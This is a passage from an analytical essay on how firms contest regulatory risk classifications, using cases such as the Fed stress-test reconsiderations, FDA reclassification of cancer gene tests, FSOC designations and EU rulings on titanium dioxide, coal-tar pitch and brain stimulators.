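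The Fed uses detailed data from each bank but generally not the bank's own models or estimates, so two banks with the same portfolio get the same result. A bank that disagrees has 15 days to request reconsideration and must explain its reasons in detail. Fed experts who did not build the models then assess the request.

Goldman Sachs made four arguments to the Federal Reserve in 2024 and won two. It showed that the Fed had predicted Goldman's future expenses using one-off costs from selling GreenSky, a lending business, and from writing down investments. The Fed agreed to exclude or adjust these costs because they would not recur. It rejected Goldman's claims that the model put too much weight on recent revenue and should not tie expenses to total assets. In its *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024), the Fed cut Goldman's capital buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent. It also told its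 staff to look for improvements in the parts of the model that Goldman had criticised.

The Fed later lowered Goldman's buffer again, to 6.1 percent, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Goldman was the first bank to win a reduction since 2020, after eight others had tried and failed.

Morgan Stanley made 14 arguments in 2025 and also won on two points. The first concerned loans it carries at market value. The bank argued that the Fed's projected losses implied that credit spreads, the extra interest risky borrowers pay, would widen nearly ten times as much as they ever had within a quarter. The Fed found that its assumptions worked badly for the bank's unusual mix of loans and concentrated the losses too early. It replaced those assumptions with lower ones based on past data from Morgan Stanley and other large banks.

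Morgan Stanley's second request concerned the part of the test in which a bank's largest trading partner defaults and repays only 10 percent of what it owes. The bank wanted a higher repayment rate. The Fed kept the rate but decided that this partner, whose name it withheld, resembled the governments and international institutions that the test already excludes, so it used the bank's next-largest partner instead. Together with the first change, this cut the buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025).

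This brought Morgan Stanley's total requirement to 11.8 percent. Its actual ratio was already higher, at 15.0 percent (Morgan Stanley, 2025), but the lower buffer still gave it more room to pay dividends, buy back shares or expand.

The Fed rejected some plausible arguments. Morgan Stanley pointed out that its financial advisers' pay depends on revenue by a fixed formula, so it would fall automatically in a recession. The Fed, which was already phasing in an adjustment for commissions, replied that the model had "functioned as intended". A model can function as intended and still be inaccurate for a particular bank. The Fed reasonably accepts some inaccuracy in order to treat all banks alike. If it adjusted the model for every bank with a convincing argument, each would ask only for the adjustments that helped it, and the results would gradually come to resemble the banks' own estimates.

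Reconsideration also corrects only the errors that make a bank's buffer too high, because a bank whose buffer is too low has no reason to complain. Even if the model set buffers too low as often as too high, fixing only the errors that banks reported would reduce capital overall. After the Morgan Stanley decision, Fed governor Michael Barr said he looked forward to the Fed also adjusting requirements that were too low (American Banker, *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*).

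### Opening the Fed's models to comment

Banks have also sought to see and influence the Fed's stress-test models before it applies them. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the test, and industry groups sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025 the Fed published its models for comment and proposed to respond to substantive comments on any major model change before implementing it.

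The models were not final in time for the 2026 test, so the Fed left existing buffers in place. The Federal Reserve's *Extension of deadlines to provide Morgan Stanley with notice* (2026) keeps Morgan Stanley's buffer at 4.3 percent until October 2027 unless the Fed acts sooner. A reduction based on the bank's condition in 2025 could therefore last two years. Barr (2026) dissented, arguing that public comment would make the tests stagnate and that the Fed should use up-to-date results.

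The Fed finalised its stress test changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It will seek comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and will base buffers on the average of two years' results. The averaging starts in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level. Barr, who cast the opposing vote, said they would significantly weaken the test.

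The two successful requests support the case for disclosure, since both banks found mistakes that the Fed had missed. But once banks know exactly how a model works, they can choose assets that look safer in the model than they are. Regular comment periods also give them repeated chances to press for changes that the Fed would refuse if only one bank asked. In 2025, Morgan Stanley argued unsuccessfully that the model used investment-banking data to predict its steadier wealth-management revenue. When the Fed finalised the new rules, it asked for comments on a revenue model that would better reflect differences between banks' businesses.

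### When a firm's model deserves weight

A regulator can rely more on a firm's model when it can often compare the predictions with outcomes. It can test a trading model about 250 times a year, but it gets far fewer useful tests of a loan model. Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 companies and estimates that each has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, when the real figure is 1.5 percent. It should expect 15 defaults in a year, not 10. But even if the bank's estimate were right, 15 or more defaults would occur by chance in about one year in twelve, assuming that companies default independently. In reality a recession affects many of them together, so the bank can plausibly blame a bad year on the economy. The regulator might need data from a whole business cycle to show that the estimate was wrong, and the bank would hold too little capital in the meantime. This is a good reason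 to trust trading models more than loan models, as the US proposal would.

A firm's risk estimates are also more credible when errors cost the firm money. Exceptions automatically raise a bank's capital requirement for trading, but the formula for loans has no such penalty. A bank does lose money if it charges too little interest on a risky loan, so it has a reason to estimate risk accurately for its own purposes. Basel rules therefore require banks to use their regulatory estimates in lending decisions as well. Yet Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained loan prices less well than those of other banks. These banks may have known more about their borrowers' risk than they told regulators.

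The Fed's stress test does not meet the first condition because it projects losses in a hypothetical recession, so neither the Fed nor a bank can check the projections against actual losses. Banks can still show that the Fed used the wrong data or treated similar cases differently, and most of the arguments that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won were of this kind.

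## Evidence that the product or the firm has been made safer

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley kept their businesses as they were and asked the Fed to measure them differently. A firm can also claim that its product was never dangerous, as a chemical company does when it shows that nobody breathes enough of its solvent to be harmed. It can claim that the product is safe under certain controls, which is usually what a device maker is claiming when it asks for class II, because that class exists for devices that need special controls. Or it can claim that the product or the firm has changed since the regulator classified it. The clearest examples of this come from finance, where a company can sell a risky business.

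A firm that relies on controls has to show that they work and that companies will follow them. If a firm says it has changed, it needs figures from before and after the change, and some reason to expect the change to last.

### Special controls for cancer gene tests

A companion diagnostic is a test that provides information essential for using a particular drug safely and effectively. FDA approved the first gene-based one for cancer in August 2011. It detects a mutation in melanoma tumours, and doctors use the result to choose patients for the drug vemurafenib. Such tests did not exist before 1976, so they went into class III automatically.

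Foundation Medicine, a US company, sells panels that read many cancer-related genes at once. In January 2024, FDA announced that it intended to reclassify most high-risk laboratory tests, including companion diagnostics. That July, Foundation Medicine petitioned FDA to move sequencing panels with a companion diagnostic use from class III to class II. FDA responded 488 days later, more than twice the statutory limit of 210, with a proposed order, *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems* (2025). The proposed order covers the panels in the petition and simpler tests that look for a single mutation. FDA said it was acting on its own initiative.

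FDA proposed the change even though errors in these tests can harm patients. A false positive can lead a doctor to prescribe a toxic drug that will not help, and a false negative can deny a patient a drug that would. Foundation Medicine (2024) had described the same harms when it commented on FDA's plan to regulate tests that laboratories design and run themselves. It reported seeing poorly validated tests misidentify patients, some of whom may have lost the chance of a life-saving treatment. This warning was consistent with the company's position that its own type of test belonged in a lower class, because that position depends on what the controls require.

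FDA identified three risks and drafted controls to reduce them. The table matches each risk with the parts of the draft regulation that address it most directly.

| Risk | Possible harm | Most relevant draft controls |
|---|---|---|
| False positive or false negative result | The patient receives a drug that cannot help, or misses one that could | Data on accuracy and precision for each gene or a justified sample of genes; clinical data from specimens like those of the intended patients |
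| The test does not work as intended | The laboratory has to repeat the test, which delays treatment | Data on the stability of samples and chemicals; validated procedures for handling samples |
| Someone misinterprets the result | The same harms as a false result | Documented rules for classifying mutations; user training where appropriate; a label that lists the gene regions the test cannot read |

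FDA's own summary is less specific, listing the same two remedies, validation studies and labelling, against all three risks. This is partly because one good accuracy study reduces several risks at once, but it also means that matching remedies to risks does little to show whether each control is strong enough. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and requires only performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so much of the protection will depend on FDA's review of each test.

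The evidence for these controls came mostly from the stricter system they would replace. FDA relied on data from 17 approved applications and one major supplement, all old enough to reuse under the six-year rule. Three of these 18 files concerned Foundation Medicine's own tests, and most of the rest belonged to its competitors. The files contained the kinds of study the draft controls would require, with results that FDA had found good enough for approval. FDA could therefore describe in advance what a convincing submission looks like, which it could not have done in 2011.

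FDA also cited the tests' safety record. By September 2025 it had received 147 reports of problems, over 95 percent of which described no known effect on a patient or involved no patient. Manufacturers had issued 27 recalls, none in the most serious class.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. FDA did not say how many tests laboratories had run, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 147 reports. More than 80 percent of the reports concerned false positives. The tests may produce more false positives than false negatives, but false negatives are also harder to notice, because a doctor who is told that a tumour lacks a mutation may have no reason to test again. The approved studies are better evidence because they compared the tests' results with clinical outcomes or with another test on the same samples.

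FDA would let a maker meet the clinical requirement by comparing its test with one that FDA has already authorised, an approach it accepted for part of a lung cancer test in 2017. A chain of such comparisons could drift from the original, as happened with surgical mesh. If each new test agrees with the one before it on 97 percent of samples, the fifth test after the original could disagree with the original on as many as 15 percent. But every maker would have to submit its own accuracy and clinical data, which most mesh makers never did. The controls therefore fix part of the 510(k)'s weakness, as long as FDA watches which test each maker chooses for comparison.

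### How the controls changed before they became final

FDA has already reclassified a related group of cancer tests, which use probes that attach to particular genes in a slice of tissue. It proposed the move to class II in June 2025 and finalized it in August 2026 in *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026). Fewer than five commenters responded, all in support, and most comments came from the device industry. FDA decided it did not need a panel of outside experts.

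FDA changed two of the controls after the comments, making both easier to meet. It allowed makers to supplement patients' samples with substitutes where suitable, because samples of rare tumours are hard to obtain. It also dropped a requirement for data on how long a test's chemicals stay stable, because it concluded that the general controls on all devices already covered this. It refused one commenter's request for more detailed labelling rules, most of which it considered duplicates. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but patients and independent scientists seldom comment on such orders, so those who negotiate the details are mainly those who must comply with them.

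Makers of already approved tests can keep selling them without a new application. If they later change a test in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, they must file a 510(k). FDA may also add or revise special controls as it learns more, without returning the whole type to class III.

The proposal for gene tests does not appear to be final yet. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) supported it in January 2026 and urged FDA to reclassify tissue tests as well, according to CAP's *FDA moves to reclassify diagnostic tests*. Illumina (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that FDA had "approved" its sequencing panel for use with another cancer drug. FDA approves class III devices and clears class II ones, so the wording suggests that class III still applies. If FDA takes 432 days, as it did for the tissue probes, it will issue the final order at the end of January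 2027.

FDA proposed a third change in November 2026, for tests that stain tumour tissue to reveal a protein. Gayed (2026) points out in *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* that one of the two companies that dominate this market had petitioned for part of the change. That company, Ventana, asked in January 2026 for a lower class for one group of these tests. Ventana is a unit of the Swiss company Roche, which also owns Foundation Medicine.

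Gayed suggests that Ventana found class III too expensive, because companies had filed about 270 supplements to only 22 original approvals. The pattern is the same for the gene tests, with 403 supplements to 35 approvals. In class II, a predetermined change control plan could replace many of these filings. The suggestion is a guess about Ventana's motives, but it would explain why companies that have already paid for approval still want the lower class, even though class III keeps rivals out. These companies would gain most from controls that fit the way they already test their products.

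### GE Capital, AIG and Prudential

In 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, and the insurers AIG and Prudential. It later released all three. A fourth company, MetLife, left through a lawsuit. The council based each successive release on less change in the company.

| Company | Designated | Released | Total assets before designation | Total assets before release |
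|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | About $540 billion (end of 2012) | About $265 billion (early 2016) |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | $549 billion (end of 2012) | $498 billion (end of 2016) |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | $709 billion (end of 2012) | $832 billion (end of 2017) |

GE Capital had financed long-term loans partly with commercial paper, short-term debt that a company must keep replacing. If investors had stopped buying it, GE Capital might have had to sell assets quickly and cut off credit to its customers, and the funds that held its paper could have lost money. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time of the Council's decision, GE Capital had more than halved its assets and cut its commercial paper from about $43 billion to $5 billion. It no longer owned a US bank or lent to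 American consumers and small businesses. The Council relied on these changes in its published explanation.

GE Capital was still a risky investment after the sales. In January 2018 General Electric disclosed that old insurance policies would cost it billions of dollars more than it had set aside. The loss hurt its shareholders without threatening the financial system, which is consistent with the Council's decision. The Council had to judge whether GE Capital could still do serious damage to others, and the company had removed most of the ways it could.

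The Council released AIG only partly because the firm had changed. The US government had rescued AIG in 2008 after losses on derivatives and securities lending. After its designation, AIG sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses and continued to reduce its derivatives and debt. But its assets had fallen by only about 9 percent since the end of 2012, and it had done most of its cutting back on the activities that caused the losses before the designation. The Council therefore also relied on new analysis of what would happen if AIG failed, including how many policyholders would cash in their policies. Three of the nine members who voted opposed the release.

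Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Last SIFI* (2018) that Prudential's release was both unwise and unlawful. He pointed out that, unlike the other two companies, Prudential had neither shrunk nor simplified its business since its designation. Its total assets had grown by 17 percent, although part of the growth was in accounts where customers bear the investment risk.

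The Council answered that it now understood Prudential's risks better. It concluded that other firms' losses would be manageable if Prudential failed, and that a forced sale of Prudential's assets was unlikely to disrupt markets seriously. It also cited the powers of New Jersey's insurance regulator, which had gained authority to supervise the whole group. The first part of this answer implies that Prudential was never as dangerous as the Council had thought in 2013. The second part is a claim that Prudential was safe under a state regulator's controls.

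Either claim could be right. If the original designation was a mistake, it would be unfair to make Prudential sell businesses to escape it. But a release on that ground is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare GE Capital's accounts for 2012 and 2016, whereas the case for Prudential depends on assumptions about how policyholders and markets would behave in a crisis. The Council's membership had also changed after the 2016 election, so critics could suspect that it had released Prudential by changing the standard. Kress's comparison shows that the Council could not defend this decision in the way it had defended GE Capital's release, though it does not prove that Prudential was still a threat.

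### What makes a change persuasive

GE Capital's evidence was strong because the Council could observe the change, undoing it would have been expensive, and it removed the way the firm could have caused harm. Buyers had paid for the businesses, and auditors had checked the accounts. To become as dangerous again, GE Capital would have had to buy or rebuild hundreds of billions of dollars of lending and persuade investors to finance it with short-term debt. That would have taken years, and the Council could have watched it happen.

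A change can meet some of these conditions and still be poor evidence of safety. A company might sell a large, safe business and keep a small one that could set off a crisis. The sale would be easy to verify and hard to reverse, but the danger would remain. Size is therefore an incomplete measure of risk, and the fall in GE Capital's commercial paper was at least as important as the fall in its assets.

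Promises are usually weaker evidence because a firm can break them cheaply. Suppose a firm would gain $50 million a year by returning to a risky practice. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching it and would fine it $200 million, the expected fine is only $20 million, so breaking the promise pays. If the firm first had to spend $100 million on rebuilding the business, it would not come out ahead until the fourth year. Better monitoring can also discourage the firm from breaking its promise. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected fine rises to $100 million, more than the firm would gain, even if returning to the old practice cost nothing.

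A regulator can accept special controls, even though most are easy to reverse, because it can enforce them. A test maker could stop checking its chemicals, but it has to show FDA its performance data before it sells the test, and FDA can act against it if it stops complying. FDA can observe some controls better than others. It receives accuracy data with the application, whereas training depends on what happens in hundreds of laboratories. A petitioner makes a better case if its product's safety depends mainly on controls that FDA can readily observe.

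The turbine owners' petition had the same problem because it left open whether companies would keep their pollution controls. Some regulators avoid such questions by ignoring safeguards during classification and considering them only in the duties that follow, as the EU does with AI models.

### When the danger returns

After FDA moves a device type to a lower class, it keeps most of the powers it needs to respond if that decision proves wrong. Makers must still report injuries and recalls, and a significant change to a device requires a new 510(k). If the controls prove too weak, FDA can revise them or move the type up to class III, as it did with mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, though that took years.

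Financial companies face less oversight after a release. The Council must re-evaluate a designated company every year, but that duty ends with the designation, as does the Federal Reserve's supervision of the company as a designated firm. If a released company became dangerous again, the Council would have to start a new case and win another two-thirds vote. The releases were unconditional, so the Council could not restore a designation on the grounds that the company had broken a condition of its release.

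The Council monitors the financial system as a whole. At its meeting on 29 September, Treasury staff presented a quarterly review of markets, banks and households, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*. But its designations committee, whose job included helping the Council consider which companies to designate, did not meet for more than four years. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) declined to judge whether the Council's existing guidance was adequate, because the proposed changes would soon alter the process. No company has been designated for over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

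The guidance has changed twice, and a third change is pending. The Council designated the three companies under a rule from April 2012 (FSOC, 2023). Under the 2019 guidance, the Council was to address risky activities across the market before considering individual firms. The 2023 guidance ended that priority. Sullivan & Cromwell reported that the Council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose restoring it. *Back to the Future* (Debevoise, 2026) says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation. The comment period closed on 14 May. The Council does not appear to have finalised the proposal, so the 2023 guidance probably remains in force.

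The proposal would give companies a chance to make themselves safer before the Council designates them. KPMG (2026) calls this chance an "off-ramp". GE Capital spent almost three years under designation. A company that knew what the Council wanted might fix the problem sooner and at less cost. The Council would also learn which changes the company was willing to make.

The main weakness of the off-ramp is that the annual re-evaluation would not apply to a company that took it, because the company would never have been designated. This might not matter much if the company had sold a business. But if it had only agreed to hold more cash or borrow for longer periods, it could reverse the change within months, and the Council would have to notice and begin again under a more demanding procedure. *Comment to FSOC*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen and two allies, objected that the proposal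 would make it harder to designate companies that threaten financial stability. The Council could meet part of this objection by using the off-ramp only for changes that are hard to undo, or by requiring companies to report regularly on changes that are easier to reverse.

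## Challenges to the regulator's own evidence

Some firms argue that the regulator's conclusion does not follow from its evidence. Unlike firms that sell a risky business or adopt new controls, they do not try to show that they are now safe enough. They usually make their argument in court, and they can win even if the product is dangerous.

### What courts review

Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard for financial designations, a US judge must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. But the agency must have considered the relevant factors and made no clear error of judgement. If it departs from its own published rules, it must say so and explain why. EU courts reviewing scientific classifications similarly look for a manifest error of assessment, which can include overlooking a relevant factor, but they may not replace the regulator's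 scientific judgement with their own.

Neither test measures the risk itself. A court that finds a fault cancels the decision, but the regulator may then gather better evidence and reach the same conclusion. A firm's defeat is also weak evidence that the classification is correct, because a well-reasoned classification can still be wrong.

The outcome also depends on which side has to justify its position. The trade group that sued over methanol lost partly because the Clean Air Act required it to supply adequate data. MetLife and the makers of titanium dioxide were in a stronger position because regulators had moved the company and the chemical into stricter categories and had to defend their reasons.

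### MetLife

In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, the largest US life insurer. Its staff had met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from the company. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court rescinded the designation. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) criticized how the Council had treated the likelihood of distress, the size of the losses and the cost of designation.

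The Council's 2012 guidance sorted the statute's factors into six categories. Three of them (size, links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing a firm's services) were meant for judging how much damage a firm's distress could do. The other three (borrowing, liquidity risk and the extent of existing regulation) were meant for judging how vulnerable the firm was to distress. When the Council designated MetLife, it used all six to judge the damage and did not assess how likely distress was.

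The Council argued that the same weaknesses determine both whether a firm gets into trouble and how far the trouble spreads. It also said that requiring a probability would set "an unduly high and falsely precise threshold". The second argument is reasonable because very large insurers fail so rarely that nobody could say with confidence whether MetLife's chance of distress was one in a hundred or one in a thousand. But the Council insisted that it had never changed its position, and the judge found that it plainly had. Under Supreme Court precedent, the Council could have changed its policy by acknowledging the change and giving good reasons, without having to prove that the new policy was better.

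The judge's more substantial objection was that the Council had not estimated the losses MetLife's failure would cause. The guidance defined a threat as a disruption of financial markets severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The Council added up what others stood to lose if MetLife paid them nothing. For example, it noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses", without estimating how much. If MetLife failed with enough assets to repay 90 percent of that debt, investors would lose about $3 billion.

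MetLife also wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that lenders could keep if MetLife defaulted. The Council replied that lenders would sell the collateral, which could lower prices and hurt other firms that held similar assets. But the Council had not estimated the effect of those sales either, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

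The ruling on costs is the most open to dispute. The year before, the Supreme Court had held that EPA must consider costs when it decides whether regulating power plants is "appropriate and necessary". The law on financial designations tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. The Council argued that the cost to MetLife was irrelevant to whether the company's distress could threaten the country, and that other parts of the same Act explicitly required cost-benefit analysis. The judge relied on the word "appropriate" and on MetLife's unanswered argument that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more vulnerable. But "appropriate" describes the decision to regulate in the power plant law, whereas in the financial law it describes only the extra factors the Council may add. An appeals court might have found that difference decisive.

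Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision left MetLife "subject to even less oversight than before the financial crisis", as Lincoln Daily News reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. The government appealed, but the Council abandoned the appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

MetLife therefore escaped designation without any finding that it was safe. It even lost its argument that its large foreign business made it ineligible, the only argument that would have barred the Council from designating it at all. The National Law Review's *MetLife Wins a Round on the Government's Dodd-Frank Act SIFI Designation* (2016) pointed out that the Council could still designate the company if it followed its own rules. The Council never tried. Instead, it added the likelihood and cost-benefit tests to its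 guidance in 2019. It dropped them in 2023, openly and after public comment, which would probably have satisfied the judge on likelihood but not on costs.

### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee chose a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, in its *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). The European Commission adopted that category for powders in which at least 1 percent of the particles are no more than 10 micrometres across.

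The committee had two inhalation studies in which rats developed lung tumours. In a 1985 study by Lee and colleagues, tumours increased only in rats that breathed 250 milligrams per cubic metre, a concentration so high that critics dismissed the result. The committee therefore relied heavily on a 1995 study by Heinrich and colleagues. They exposed female rats to about 10 milligrams per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, for two years, and kept the survivors for another six months. Thirteen of 100 exposed rats developed adenocarcinomas, a malignant tumour, compared with one of 217 controls. The exposed rats also had four malignant tumours of another type and 16 benign tumours of a type not reported in the controls.

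The dispute was over whether the rats' lungs had been so full of dust that the result had no bearing on ordinary exposure. Cells called macrophages swallow inhaled particles and carry them out of the lungs. When macrophages take in too much, they slow down, particles build up, and the lung becomes chronically inflamed, which can eventually cause tumours. Toxicologists call this lung overload. In 1988 the toxicologist Paul Morrow proposed that clearance slows markedly when particles fill 6 percent of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at about 60 percent.

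Morrow estimated that all the macrophages in a rat's lungs have a volume of about 25 cubic millimetres. The loading is the volume of the dust divided by that figure, and the volume of the dust is its mass divided by its density:

loading = mass of dust ÷ (density × 25 mm³)

Heinrich's rats had about 40 milligrams of titanium dioxide in their lungs. The committee used a density of 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the density of a solid particle, and put the loading at about 40 percent, well below the level at which the lungs almost stop clearing particles. But the particles were 15 to 40 nanometres across, and particles this small clump together. A clump contains empty space, so it is less dense than a solid particle and takes up more room for the same mass. The table shows how the loading changes with density. The densities below 4.3 are illustrative, since nobody established the right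 figure in court.

| Assumed density (mg/mm³) | Empty space in each clump | Volume of 40 mg of dust | Macrophage loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | None | 9.3 mm³ | 37% |
| 2.7 | 37% | 14.8 mm³ | 59% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 20.0 mm³ | 80% |

If a little over a third of each clump was empty space, the rats were at the point where their lungs almost stop clearing particles. The committee had said earlier in the same opinion that the particles clumped, when it discussed where they settle in the lungs, but it did not consider clumping when it calculated the overload.

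Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022 in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*. The court held that the committee had made a manifest error by using the density of solid particles. It also held that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer that the law requires, because the tumours came from the amount of dust in the lungs, and other dusts of low toxicity have the same effect.

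France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the higher court to overturn the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide The Court of Justice Upholds the Annulment of TiO₂ Classification*. In her view, the General Court had simply disagreed with the experts' assessment. She also argued that a hazard can be intrinsic to a substance in a particular form, such as a fine powder.

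The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. But the General Court was right that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. The Court of Justice did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic property", because the committee's error over density was enough to decide the case.

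Ignoring a factor is harder to distinguish from assessing it wrongly than this ruling implies. A judge who says the committee should have considered clumping must already believe that clumping matters to the result, which is partly a scientific judgement. That judgement was easy here because a clump plainly takes up more space than a solid particle of the same mass. It would be much harder if the experts disagreed about whether the omitted factor mattered.

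The annulment does not show that inhaling titanium dioxide is safe, or even that the Heinrich study is unreliable. Morrow's model is rough, and the committee acknowledged that scientists might not generally accept it. For the most heavily exposed rats in Lee's study, the formula gives a physically impossible loading of over 600 percent. The formula's macrophage volume is also questionable, as well as its density. The volume of 25 cubic millimetres is for a lung weighing 1.5 grams, but the lungs of Heinrich's rats had grown to about 5 grams, and inflamed lungs contain more macrophages. A larger volume would lower the loading and offset some of the error in density.

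The committee also had evidence of overload that did not depend on density. Heinrich's team found that the exposed rats took about a year to clear half of the particles, compared with two to three months in the controls. Clearance was very slow but had not stopped. International test guidelines discourage exposures that push this half-time beyond about a year, so the study was close to the limit. The committee could have based its case on these measurements, though critics could have used them too. Studies of workers had not suggested a link between titanium dioxide and cancer, but those studies also had weaknesses.

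France or another member state can still propose a classification that takes clumping into account. The proposal would also have to address the argument about intrinsic properties, because no higher court has decided whether the General Court was right on that point.

### Coal-tar pitch

The error in the coal-tar pitch case was larger and easier to see. Coal-tar pitch is the thick black residue left after distilling coal tar, and manufacturers use it mainly to make electrodes for aluminium smelting. In 2013 the Commission classified one type as very toxic to aquatic life in both the short and long term. The Spanish producer Bilbaína de Alquitranes and several other companies sued.

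The Commission relied on a calculation that added up the toxicity of 16 of the many compounds in pitch. These 16, all polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, together made up 9.2 percent of the pitch. Under this summation method, the regulator multiplies each constituent's share of the substance by a factor that is higher for more toxic constituents. If the total reaches 25 percent, the regulator puts the whole substance in the most toxic category. Constituents that make up 9.2 percent of a substance reach that total if their average factor is about 2.7.

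The method counts every constituent as if it dissolved fully and reached the fish. But the scientific opinion on which the Commission relied reported that at most 0.0014 percent of the pitch dissolves in water. For ten grams of pitch in a litre of water, the calculation in effect assumed that 920 milligrams of toxic compounds would dissolve. At the reported solubility, no more than 0.14 milligrams could, about 6,600 times less. If only the dissolved part counted, the average factor would have to be almost 18,000 to reach the same threshold.

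The General Court annulled the aquatic classification in October 2015 because the Commission had not taken the substance's low solubility into account. The Commission appealed, arguing that the law prescribed the summation method and did not allow it to consider solubility. In November 2017 the Court of Justice rejected the appeal and ruled that the Commission could not apply the method automatically when it had evidence that the method's main assumption did not hold.

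Pitch may still be harmful to aquatic life. Some of the 16 compounds can kill small aquatic animals at a few micrograms per litre, especially in sunlight, and 0.14 milligrams is 140 micrograms. The calculation greatly overstated how much of the pitch would dissolve, but a better one might still have put pitch in a high category. The annulment left in place the separate classification of pitch as a carcinogen.

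### Brain stimulators

Companies sell brain stimulators to consumers who want to concentrate, sleep or perform better. The devices send weak currents or magnetic fields through the skull. EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Since 2021 it has also covered some products without a medical purpose, including these stimulators. In December 2022 the Commission moved the non-medical stimulators from class I to class III, so manufacturers must run clinical investigations, with very few exceptions.

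The Commission cited "available scientific evidence" that the devices could cause lasting and possibly irreversible changes to the brain. Six member states had asked for the regulatory change and submitted five references. In *From speculation to regulation*, Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues (2026) checked the 12 side effects named in the regulation against those references. All 12 appeared in two related publications by the ethicist Hannah Maslen and colleagues, mostly in the same order as in the regulation. Those publications discussed how to regulate devices for cognitive enhancement and were not intended as safety reviews.

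Only five of the 12 side effects had references that attributed them to the kind of device being regulated. Fatigue, irritability and tics came from passages about neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain activity and no current enters the brain. For "atypical brain development", Maslen's group had cited a paper on how the brain matures and how injuries disrupt it, but the paper did not show that stimulators cause such injuries. For abnormal brain activity, they had cited another ethics paper, which contained speculation about the risk but no data.

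The other references gave no more support. One was a survey of public attitudes, and another an experiment on the motor cortex that reported no adverse effects. The last was a report in which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded that there was "little danger" from the currents and magnetic pulses themselves.

The six critics have a stake in the outcome. They all work at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, in sport science, psychology and energy engineering, and they argue that the rule could drive brain-stimulation research out of Europe. Readers can easily check their comparison of the regulation with its sources, so this stake matters little there. It matters more for their conclusion that class IIb would be high enough, which depends on how they weigh the remaining uncertainty.

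An industry stakeholder brought this challenge to the European Ombudsman rather than the courts in March 2023. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission check whether its evidence was comprehensive and up to date. The Commission then asked its scientific committee on health and environmental risks to review the research published since April 2017. The committee assessed 907 sources and, in its preliminary opinion, described the techniques as generally safe when operators follow established protocols and screen users properly. It found that most side effects were mild and brief, and that seizures were rare. It found no evidence of lasting harm under standard conditions but said the risks of frequent, long-term use were uncertain.

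Rethwilm and colleagues argue that this supports a lower class. They compare the stimulators with MRI scanners, which can also cause severe injuries but are in class IIa because hospitals control how they are used. The comparison is weak for a headset that someone uses alone at home every day, without screening or trained staff. The Commission's concern about long-lasting effects applies most to that kind of use. The law also requires these products to have very low risk because they offer no medical benefit to weigh against the risk.

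The later review confirms some of the side effects listed in the regulation, including headaches, skin irritation and seizures. The Commission was therefore partly right, although its sources did not support its claims well. But the unsupported items have also had consequences. An ethics committee at one institution suspended all its votes on brain-stimulation research, including research on medical devices, after it saw the list, and the stimulators remain in class III.

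### Errors of science and gaps in reasoning

| Classification | Main fault | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife as a threat to financial stability | The Council departed from its guidance without saying so, assumed the losses and ignored the costs | It dropped its appeal and rewrote its guidance |
| Titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen | The committee ignored clumping when it calculated lung overload | The Commission lost its appeal, and the annulment stands |
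| Coal-tar pitch as very toxic to aquatic life | The calculation assumed that nearly insoluble compounds dissolve | The Commission lost its appeal, and the annulment stands |
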